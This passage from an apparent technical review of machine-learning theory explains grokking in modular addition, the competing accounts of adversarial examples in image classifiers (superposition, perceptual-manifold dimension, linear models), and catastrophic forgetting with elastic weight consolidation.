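Nanda and colleagues attribute sudden generalisation to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The wave algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards it. Their networks took much longer to generalise with less weight decay, and never generalised without it or a similar penalty. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) give a related explanation in *Omnigrok*, based on the overall size of the weights. Networks can fit the training data over a wide range of weight sizes but generalise only in a narrower one, so a network that starts with large weights fits the data first and generalises after the weights have shrunk. They used this explanation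 to help produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to help eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

However, weight decay cannot be essential. Gromov's network grokked under plain gradient descent with no penalty, and Power and colleagues turned weight decay off in their million-step run. The weights in Gromov's network even started to grow when it began to generalise.

A second explanation is that the network moves slowly from the lazy to the rich regime of training. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the network first fits its training examples with the features its starting weights provide, and only later learns useful ones. They expect generalisation to be delayed if the starting features suit the task badly, the network starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalise eventually but not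 so much that training and test loss fall together.

Unlike the first explanation, this one predicts that a network that is rich from the start will generalise without delay. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists several ways to make a network rich, such as smaller starting weights, a scaled-down output or larger targets. It reports that Kumar and colleagues removed the delay with such methods in various settings. Smaller starting weights would also fit Liu and colleagues' explanation, but scaling the output or the targets doesn't change the starting weights, so their size alone can't be the cause of the delay.

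The two explanations are compatible if weight decay speeds up the move from the lazy regime to the rich one. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training this way, as a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift to the rich one. Without weight decay, the transition tends to come later and be less sharp.

In a third account, two circuits compete, one that memorises and one that generalises. Weight decay favours whichever can produce the same scores with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits Varma and others with two successful predictions from this idea. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised stops generalising when it trains further on too little data. The other is "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to only partial accuracy. The move from lazy to rich training does not obviously explain ungrokking, since the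 network already has the right features.

Wang and colleagues gave 10% of the training examples random answers, and their results also suggest that memorisation and generalisation are partly separate. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything and failed on new pairs. With a decay of 0.0001, it learned the rule but still remembered the wrong answers. With 0.0005 it kept only the rule, and with 0.001 training failed. But the memorising and generalising circuits may be less distinct than their names imply. In He and colleagues' networks, the solution that memorised the data already consisted of waves, with several frequencies mixed in each neuron. Weight decay later removed the weaker frequencies.

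In neural networks trained on modular addition, a lazy start seems to cause the delay before generalisation, and weight decay mostly affects its length. Neither is likely to explain every case of grokking. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no features to learn. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

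### Two algorithms for one task

Networks much like Nanda and colleagues' can solve the same task differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the algorithm described above the clock, because it adds angles, and found that some similar transformers prefer another one, the pizza. This second algorithm starts by averaging the points for a and b on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

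The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza, and that line identifies the answer.

The factor in front is close to zero when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, and the signal almost disappears. Modulo 113, with k = 1 and numbers that are 56 apart, the factor is 0.014. Other frequencies can make up for this, because the same two numbers are not opposite on every circle. In a two-layer network, He and colleagues found a related flaw. Even with all frequencies and evenly spread phases, when the network computes a + b, its scores have false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the answers 6 and 10 get half the boost that 8 gets.

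Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention can abruptly switch the algorithm it learns between the clock and the pizza. A single network also often contains several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm. Because waves in the weights are not enough to identify the algorithm, one also has to check whether the scores depend on the difference between a and b, which they do for the pizza but not for the clock.

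### Waves in large language models

Ordinary addition contains a modular problem, since the last digit of a sum is the sum of the last digits modulo 10. Marchetti and colleagues cite three groups, one in 2024 and two in 2025, that reported similar waves in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. One would hope to find such waves if the toy model had captured something general.

The waves may still have a different origin. The statistics of text are enough to place the months on a circle in a language model, and numbers in text could have regularities of their own. To show that a model uses its waves to add, one has to remove them and check whether addition fails, as Nanda and colleagues did. Even then, the derivations above would not explain how the waves arose, because they cover only shallow networks trained on a single task.

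Nobody has shown that language models learn addition through the same three stages. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes grokking as the setting where progress measures have worked most completely. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to find these measures for one task in a one-layer network, and a large model has many more circuits to disentangle.

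## Adversarial examples in networks with more features than neurons

A small network can encode everything it needs for modular addition in a few waves, but an image classifier has to encode fur, wheels, beaks and many other properties, and it may not have enough neurons to give each property its own. Changing a photograph of a panda so slightly that people hardly notice can make a classifier label it as something else. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example, and some of them attribute this weakness to the shortage of neurons.

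Anyone who has the network's weights can easily find such a change. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel in the direction that increases the loss, by the same small amount. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Each photograph in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and attacks are usually limited to changing each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network whose accuracy falls from 94.78% on ordinary test images to 0% under a set of strong attacks within this limit.

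The most effective defence is adversarial training, which computes attacks as the network trains and adds the altered images to the training data. One of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined still classifies 71% of images correctly under attack. But the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and Huang notes in *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* that people do not learn this way.

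### Packing features into too few neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show what a shortage of neurons does. Its input x is a list of n features. The network squeezes them into m neurons, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction that encodes feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Many features of photographs are sparse. For example, most parts of most images contain no dog's head. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on more important features.

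With five features and two neurons, what the network encodes depends on how sparse the features are. If all the features are always present, it encodes the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it encodes four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it encodes all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Encoding more features than there are neurons is called superposition, and it means that the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Without the ReLU, the network never does this and keeps only the m most important features, where m is the number of neurons.

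A calculation with two equally important features and one neuron shows why sparsity matters. Let each feature be present with probability p. If the network encodes the first feature and always outputs the average of the second, its expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. It can instead encode the first feature as positive activity and the second as negative activity. With ReLU outputs, it then makes errors only when both features are present. The expected error is p²/3, which is smaller when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, sharing the neuron reduces the error from 0.031 to 0.003. When Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and importance of the features, their trained networks switched abruptly between such solutions, as in a phase transition.

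### How small changes add up

Sharing has a price. If every direction v has length 1 and feature i has activity aᵢ, the network's reading of feature j, before the bias and ReLU, is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose that feature j stands for a wheel, and that 100 other features each overlap with it by vⱼ · vᵢ = 0.1. In a photograph without a wheel, perhaps two of the 100 are fully active, which gives a false reading of 0.2. A bias of −0.2 followed by ReLU removes this interference. If an attacker then raises all 100 features by 0.05, each adds only 0.005 to the reading, but together they add 0.5, and the network registers a wheel at half strength. If the 100 changes had random signs, they would typically add up to only about 0.05 in either direction. The attack works because the gradient shows which sign each change needs in order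 to increase the reading.

Elhage and colleagues calculated the most harmful attack on their network, limiting its length to 10% of the average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per neuron. If F directions of length 1 are spread evenly through m dimensions, the squares of one direction's dot products with all F directions, including itself, add up to F/m. We would therefore expect the most harmful attack on a feature to cause a squared error proportional to F/m, as long as ReLU does not cut off the error. More training data would not reduce this vulnerability, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

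Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of this applies to practical networks, because adversarial examples also have good explanations that do not involve superposition.

### Changing sparsity, and training against attacks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition is at least a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They trained 30 networks to represent 100 features with 20 neurons, varying how often each feature was present from 100% to 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, with one dip where the features formed opposite pairs and each overlapped with only one other.

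Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should work against the effect they found. They also tested whether training for robustness reduces superposition, by training the same kind of network on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were more robust than the ordinary ones and had fewer features per neuron, with about half the average interference between features.

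The second experiment has a weakness too. Gorton and Lewis count features by adding up the squares of all the weights, on the assumption that each encoded feature has a direction of length 1. Shrinking every weight by 10% would lower this count by 19% without removing any feature. There is reason to think that adversarial training shrinks weights. In a linear model with weights w, the worst change of length δ shifts the output by δ‖w‖, so the loss on one example becomes

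(|y − w · x| + δ‖w‖)².

In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) shows that training on this loss behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a penalty on large weights that both adjust during training. Adversarial training changes a single linear output even though that output has no superposition to remove. Some of the added robustness in Gorton and Lewis's networks could come from the same effect. Those networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to the arrangement of the features.

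Nobody knows the true features of a practical network, so superposition is hard to measure. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had been adversarially trained with attacks of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activity by combining a few directions from a large learned set. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks better. Less superposition in those networks could explain this, but so could activity that varied along fewer dimensions.

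Attacks also switched on additional features. In the last stage of ResNet18, an ordinary image activated 126 autoencoder features on average, and an image altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. The single-step attack hardly changed the number in that stage but raised it in earlier layers.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) contradicts the simplest version of the theory, in which adversarial examples come from superposition alone. If that were true, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. The paper measures superposition by estimating how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference and comparing this with the number it has. Adversarial training reduces superposition when the task is hard for the size of the network, but it can increase the number of features when the task is easy and the network has capacity to spare.

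### Predicting an attack from the geometry

A theory of adversarial examples should also predict which changes to an image will fool a network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task for which they could calculate these changes. The input contains evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so one can recalculate it after any change. A linear network compresses the evidence into m neurons, then calculates a score for each class.

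The change of a given length that most raises the score of class B over that of class A is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_B − w_A),

where Wₑ compresses the input and w_A and w_B are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. The best attack alters the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_B − w_A, even if that class is neither A nor B.

Take five classes in two neurons, arranged as a pentagon in the order A to E. An attack of length 0.2 that is meant to turn an A into a B has this effect:

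| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.42 | −0.13 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.31 |

The evidence for A is still stronger than for any other class, but the network outputs B. The largest changes are to C and E, which seem unrelated to the decision. A network with one neuron per class would compare 0.53 with 0.47 and still output A.

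Stevinson and colleagues compared these calculated attacks with ones that projected gradient descent found. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two neurons, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten neurons and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 neurons. For random directions it was zero. When they gave the network as many neurons as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

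The same geometry explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Classes whose evidence often occurs together end up with directions that interfere little with each other. When the data contained no such correlations, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the evidence for certain pairs of classes occurred together, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change the best attack, because that attack depends only on the angles between directions.

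Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which apply attention to small patches of an image. They inserted a narrow layer before the class scores and used the angles between class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two neurons. With ten neurons it was 0.16, although the attacks they measured still succeeded. The narrowest layer also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 89% to 59%, so few people would use such a network.

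Superposition can also arise without a narrow layer, because weight decay tends to confine a network's activity to fewer dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in a network with enough dimensions for its features, that may be something other than superposition. Their main tests cover only the directions for whole classes, so they don't show how much interference between features in earlier layers contributes.

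### The set of images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues start from the images instead of the neurons. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as all the images to which the network assigns that class with high confidence:

{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where D is the number of values in an image. Unlike the object manifolds in the account of how deep networks untangle objects, which consist of a layer's responses to real photographs, this set contains every image that the network would accept, including ones that look like nothing at all. To sample it for the class "cat", Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is more than 90% confident that it sees a cat.

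They measure the dimension of these samples with the participation ratio, the formula that Zhou and Huang applied to layers of neurons. It is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, which infers the dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, has a similar problem. The images it matches to a meaningless string of letters have as many dimensions as those it matches to "a photo of a bedroom".

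If a network's "cat" images extend in almost every direction, any other image should be close to one of them. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of its radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. It arises because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when one squares the difference.

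With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, R is about 19.3. For d = 20, the formula gives 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. For d = 3,072, it gives 11, which is too low because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. An exact projection onto the ellipsoid gives about 52, close to the roughly 50 that Salvatore and colleagues report from simulations. An attack within the usual limit has a squared length of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or 3.0. The ellipsoid model explains why the distance shrinks as the dimension grows, but the distance it predicts is still too large for a real attack.

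Dimension alone cannot determine the distance. Suppose a network classifies an image as bright if its average pixel value is above 0.5. The images it classifies as bright vary in all 3,072 dimensions, yet no attack within the usual limit can raise an image's average from 0.4 to above 0.5.

Trained networks provide better evidence. Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, although nobody had trained them to have this property. The average squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for real photographs. In one of these networks, samples for the horse, dog and deer classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and people could recognise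 the animals in some of them. Almost all samples from other manifolds looked like noise.

These two results are not fully independent. The search starts from noise, which has 3,072 dimensions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the manifold is close by, the samples barely move and keep most of the noise's dimensions, so the measured dimension is high. The correlation with robustness also doesn't show whether a lower dimension makes a network robust or adversarial training produces both separately. Testing this would require lowering the dimension without adversarial training and then attacking the network.

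### Older explanations

An early explanation, from 2015, was that networks are too linear. If 3,072 inputs have weights of equal size and each input changes by the same small amount, the weighted sum shifts 55 times as far when every change has the same sign as its weight as it typically does when the signs are random. Salvatore and colleagues object that many-step attacks work better than one-step attacks, which suggests that the curvature of the network's response matters too.

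Ilyas and others argued in 2019 that networks rely on features that predict the class but that people cannot see, such as faint patterns in the pixels. Gorton and Lewis recount one of the supporting experiments, in which Ilyas's team altered images so that a network would assign them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition could also explain this result, since an attack activates a mixture of features that are useful in their own right.

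*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and others, 2018) proposes a third, purely geometric explanation. Suppose the data lie evenly on a sphere of radius 1 and a classifier is wrong on a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the sphere. In three dimensions, a point on the equator is 1.37 from the nearest error. In 500 dimensions the distance is 0.10, because nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator and the cap reaches almost down to it. Even a very accurate classifier would then have errors close to almost every input. Photographs, however, do not fill such a sphere. With 20 dimensions, about as many as the second method finds in photographs of one class, the distance is about 0.5.

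For linear classifiers there are exact results. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, use a teacher-student model and call an attack consistent if it leaves the teacher's score unchanged. Such an attack has to be at right angles to the teacher's weights, so it can use only the part of the student's weights, ŵ⊥, that is also at right angles to them. An attack of length ε on input x exists if and only if

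ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ · x|.

For random Gaussian inputs with d dimensions and a typical length of 1, the probability that an input is open to attack is

2Φ(ε√d √(1 − R²)) − 1,

where R is now the cosine of the angle between the student's and the teacher's weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A student with R = 0.95 classifies 90% of ordinary inputs correctly. If the attack can be a tenth as long as the input, about 25% of inputs are vulnerable when d = 100, and 92% when d = 3,072.

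The student in this model is a single neuron with access to every input, so it does not need superposition. It is vulnerable because it has not learned the teacher's weights exactly, and in high dimensions a small error in their direction makes the student easy to attack.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations cover many of the same facts, so the useful experiments are those where their predictions differ. One such experiment is to add training data. In the linear model, vulnerability disappears as the student's weights approach the teacher's. Superposition remains even with unlimited data, and so do the faint patterns described by Ilyas and others, if they really predict the class.

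Adding neurons should help if superposition causes adversarial examples, and help much less if patterns in the data cause them. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, adding enough neurons eliminated adversarial examples. The standard CIFAR-10 network distinguishes only ten classes and still fails completely under attack, so a shortage of neurons for the classes themselves can hardly be the reason. A shortage of neurons for features in earlier layers might be, but nobody has yet manipulated this directly in a practical network.

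If attacks exploit patterns in the data, an attack made for one network should transfer to others trained on the same kind of data. In the artificial task without correlations, 95% of attacks failed to transfer between networks trained on the same distribution. Superposition can therefore cause failures of transfer that the data alone would not predict. Real photographs are full of correlations, however, and both explanations predict that attacks on them will transfer often.

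Comparing superposition with the dimension of perceptual manifolds may be the most informative test. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* identifies conditions in which adversarial training adds features. If the perceptual manifolds of the same networks shrank in dimension while superposition grew, that would favour Salvatore and colleagues' explanation. If their dimension also grew while the networks became more robust, that would be evidence against both explanations.

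### Robustness from separated clusters

Huang's group has tried to make a network robust without showing it any attacks. Xie, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Fermi-Bose Machine achieves both generalization and adversarial robustness*, train each hidden layer separately on pairs of images. If D² is the squared distance between a layer's responses to the two images, the loss for a pair is

½D² if the labels match, and ½φ(d_F − D²) if they differ,

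where φ is a smooth version of ReLU. Images of the same digit move together, while images of different digits move apart until their squared distance reaches the target d_F. The names come from physics, where bosons can share a state and identical fermions cannot. Pairing also yields many training signals from few images: a batch with two zeros and eight ones contains 29 matching pairs and 16 non-matching ones.

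Xie and colleagues solved a version with one neuron and two clouds of random inputs. Three order parameters describe the weights, and accuracy rises with d_F until it levels off. They then trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 handwritten digits. With a suitable d_F, it classified new digits better than a conventionally trained network of the same size and was more robust to random noise and to attacks using the fast gradient sign method. Robustness to both rose sharply within a narrow range of d_F.

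The evidence is too thin to show that this method resolves the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, as *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* says it does. Random noise is a weak test, and a single-step attack can fail because the gradient is close to zero. Elhage and colleagues ran into this problem in their toy model and had to calculate the attacks directly. Xie and colleagues did not test the method against projected gradient descent or on photographs. If it stayed robust in both tests, that would be good evidence that the distance between clusters matters independently of adversarial training.

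### Why people are not fooled

None of these theories yet explains why human vision is so much more robust to adversarial examples than artificial networks are. Brains also spread information over many neurons, and Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition is closely related to population codes in neuroscience. Attributing human robustness to less superposition would require evidence that the human visual system represents fewer features per neuron than artificial networks do.

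The usual comparison is also unfair to the networks. Salvatore and colleagues claim only that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. An attacker designs those changes using the network's own gradient, and in Stevinson and colleagues' experiments most attacks failed even on a second network if its features were arranged differently. A brain could therefore have adversarial examples of its own and still be unaffected by a network's. Nobody can calculate a brain's gradient, so to look for such examples, researchers would have to fit a model to the responses of particular visual neurons and use it to design images for them. A fair test would also show people each image only briefly, because people can look at a picture several times while most classifiers process it once.

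The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions for human concepts has a similar problem. Salvatore and colleagues measured it on collections of photographs, without asking people what they would accept as a cat. People also recognise cats in cartoons and line drawings. They still see a cat after a faint random change to every pixel, so strictly speaking the set of images they accept extends a little way in all 3,072 directions. That set may well be very thin in most directions, but measuring how thin would require altering photographs in many directions and recording when people stop seeing the cat.

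## Continual learning on two tasks in sequence

A neural network that trains on one task and then only on another often loses its ability to do the first. Psychologists described this in 1989, and it is now known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, demonstrated it with images of handwritten digits. They made each new task by choosing a new way to shuffle the pixels and applying it to every image. As soon as a network started training on a second shuffle, its error on the first rose steeply, and it kept rising with further training. This happens because gradient descent changes whichever weights lower the current loss, and the old task no longer contributes to that loss.

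Brains seem much less prone to this forgetting, and two well-known explanations are replay and synaptic consolidation. In the replay account, the brain stores recent episodes and replays them among new experiences, which has the same effect as mixing the tasks. In the consolidation account, synapses that matter for an old skill become harder to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments on mice in which learning a skill enlarged some of the small spines on which neurons receive signals. The enlarged spines persisted while the mice learned other tasks, and when experimenters selectively erased them, the mice lost the skill.

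### Two input directions

A linear model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. In this example, the weights (1, 1) would solve both tasks. Task 1 has one input, (1, 0), with the answer 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the weights (1, 0). These solve task 1, but the second weight is still off by 1. We call the size of this remaining error b.

The input for task 2 has length 1 and lies at an angle θ to the first. Training can move the weights only along this new direction. At 45 degrees the right answer is 1.41, and the weights move to (1.5, 0.5). The model now answers 1.5 on task 1 instead of 1, so its squared error there has risen from 0 to 0.25. In general, the weights move by b sin θ along the new direction, and a fraction cos θ of that movement changes the answer to task 1. The loss on task 1 becomes

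(b sin θ cos θ)² = b² sin²(2θ)/4.

At 0 degrees the second task requires no correction, and at 90 degrees the correction does not affect the first task. Forgetting is greatest at 45 degrees, so moderately similar tasks interfere most.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, extended this analysis to tasks with many inputs, for which several angles describe the relation between the two sets. They proved that two tasks cause no forgetting, whatever their labels, exactly when every one of these angles is 0 or 90 degrees. They also found that repetition changes which tasks are hardest. After n rounds of both tasks, the loss on task 1 in the small example is

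b² (cos²θ)^(2n−1) sin²θ.

Five rounds of training on both tasks reduce forgetting from 0.25b² to 0.001b² when the tasks are 45 degrees apart, but only from 0.029b² to 0.023b² when they are 10 degrees apart. Very similar tasks cause little forgetting at first, but the model takes a long time to find weights that fit both.

Forgetting can be far worse over a long sequence of tasks than over two. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which each task is similar to the one before, yet by the end the model has forgotten almost everything. But if the same set of tasks repeats, either in a cycle or in random order, forgetting eventually falls to zero.

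Larger models have an advantage in this setting. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) points out that random inputs in p dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√p. With 10,000 dimensions, two random inputs are typically more than 89 degrees apart, and the loss on task 1 rises by only about 0.0001b². But real inputs are not random, and two tasks that use photographs will share many directions.

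### Similar features and similar readouts

In the linear example, the inputs change but one rule covers both tasks. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) kept the inputs the same and changed the rule. They used two teachers with one hidden neuron each and a student with two, enough to represent both teachers. The student learned from one teacher and then the other. For the second task, it received a new set of output weights, called a readout, but kept adjusting the same input weights.

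The order parameters are the overlaps of the student neurons' input weights with those of the teachers' neurons and with each other. Together with the readouts, they determine the student's error on both tasks. Lee and colleagues derived equations for how the overlaps and readouts change during training, and the solutions closely matched simulations with 10,000 input dimensions.

Forgetting was again greatest at intermediate similarity, measured here by the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' weights. Lee and colleagues suggest that when these weights are at right angles, the student can easily devote a neuron to each teacher. When the teachers were identical, the student forgot quickly at first but then mostly recovered, presumably because the untrained readout initially caused misleading changes to the input weights. Lee and colleagues note that *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*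 (2020) had found the same pattern in deep networks trained on photographs.

Similarity also had a mixed effect on learning the second task. Students whose two teachers were similar improved faster at first, but only those whose teachers were nearly unrelated learned the task fully. The others got stuck, although they would have learned it from random starting weights.

Two tasks can be similar in their features or in their readouts. Telling odd digits from even ones and telling small digits from large ones could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could share a readout. Lee and colleagues varied the two kinds of similarity separately in simulations of wider networks. Early progress on the second task depended roughly on the sum of the two similarities. Whether one kind of similarity protects a network depends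 on when one measures forgetting. Similar readouts made forgetting start faster, yet its peak was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical. After long training, forgetting was lowest when the tasks were identical in both respects.

### Conflict between tasks

Lee and colleagues' student had a separate readout for each task, so it could give different answers to the same input. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, also studied networks that must use one readout for everything. In the simplest version of their theory, the hidden weights stay at their random starting values, as they nearly do in the lazy regime. After task 2, the loss on the training examples of task 1, relative to the size of the labels, is

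F = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule).

Both order parameters compare the readout weights that would solve each task on its own. The relevant-feature similarity γ_RF measures how much these weights rely on features that the two tasks' inputs share. The rule similarity γ_rule measures how far the weights agree along those features. Shan and colleagues call the difference γ_RF − γ_rule the conflict, which is large when both tasks rely on the same features but use them differently.

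With one example per task, and features of equal length at an angle θ, the formula gives

F = cos²θ (1 − cos θ)² if the labels are the same,
F = cos²θ (1 + cos θ)² if they are opposite.

At 10 degrees, forgetting is 0.0002 when the labels match and 3.8 when they are opposite. A network that always output zero would score 1, so a score of 3.8 means the network's output has almost reversed. At 80 degrees, the labels matter much less, and forgetting is 0.02 or 0.04.

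These results agree with the formula for linear regression, because b also depends on the labels. Only enormous weights can give opposite answers to two nearly identical inputs, so the error left to correct after task 1 is very large. Evron and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that one set of weights of limited size solves all the tasks. Very similar tasks therefore cause little forgetting only if they also assign similar labels to similar inputs.

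Shan and colleagues tested the formula on tasks made from photographs, varying how many images the tasks shared and how many labels were reversed. The formula accurately predicted forgetting on these tasks and on standard sequences of image tasks, whereas the overlap between the inputs alone did not predict it. Deeper networks forgot less of the first task after learning the second, because depth reduced the conflict between the tasks. Depth helped less over long sequences, where it slowed the buildup of forgetting but hardly changed the final level.

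When each task has its own readout and changes to the hidden weights are penalised very strongly, the outcome depends instead on α, the number of training examples per hidden neuron. When α is below 1, the network can fit task 2 with its new readout alone, so it leaves the hidden weights unchanged and forgets nothing. Above 1, it has to change the hidden weights. Up to a threshold α_c, these changes do not affect its answers on task 1, but it fails completely on new examples of task 2, even though it fits the training examples. Above α_c, it generalises on task 2 but forgets part of task 1.

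The threshold is α_c = 1/γ_sim², where γ_sim is 1 for identical tasks and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For handwritten digits with slightly shuffled pixels, γ_sim was 0.81 and the threshold 1.5. With more shuffling, γ_sim was 0.56 and the threshold 3.2, so a network with 1,000 hidden neurons would need more than 3,200 examples. The abrupt changes occurred at the predicted thresholds, and networks trained by gradient descent behaved qualitatively the same. A network may therefore retain its first task fully without having learned anything useful from its second. A weaker penalty can avoid this failure but causes some forgetting.

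### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' remedy, elastic weight consolidation, makes the penalty different for each weight. While the network learns task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²,

where θ*_A,i is the value of weight i after task A and λ sets the importance of the old task. Fᵢ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, the same matrix that separates stiff from sloppy directions:

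Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y|x, θ)/∂θᵢ)² over the examples of task A.

Fᵢ is large if a small change in the weight would strongly affect the probability of the right answer. The penalty therefore strongly resists changes to the weights on which task A depends and lets the others change more freely. Estimating Fᵢ requires little old data. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* found that 200 images were enough for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

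In the two-weight example, task 1 uses only the first weight, so F is 1 for that weight and 0 for the other. Training on task 2 then makes the whole correction through the second weight, and the model ends at (1, 1), which solves both tasks. This works only because the direction that matters for task 1 lies along a single weight. If task 1 had the input (0.71, 0.71), both weights would have F = 0.5, and elastic weight consolidation would be no better than a uniform penalty, even though weights that solve both tasks still exist. The full matrix would identify the right direction, but its number of entries is the square of the number of weights.

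On the shuffled digits, a uniform penalty protected the old task but kept the network from learning the new one properly. Elastic weight consolidation let it do both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari video games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. The total score stayed below 1 with ordinary training, whereas an agent with elastic weight consolidation learned several games. Besides the penalty, these agents had a module for recognising the current game, a few weights reserved for each game and a short-term store of experiences to replay. The method remains a standard reference point, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes it among the approaches for training a large model in stages.

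### The old solution as an anchor

Li, Huang and colleagues (2022) derived a related method from statistical physics in *Statistical mechanics of continual learning*. They use a student perceptron whose weights are +1 or −1, and two teachers with an adjustable overlap. For each weight, the student stores an average value mᵢ between −1 and 1 instead of a definite value. An average of 0.9 means the weight is +1 with 95% probability.

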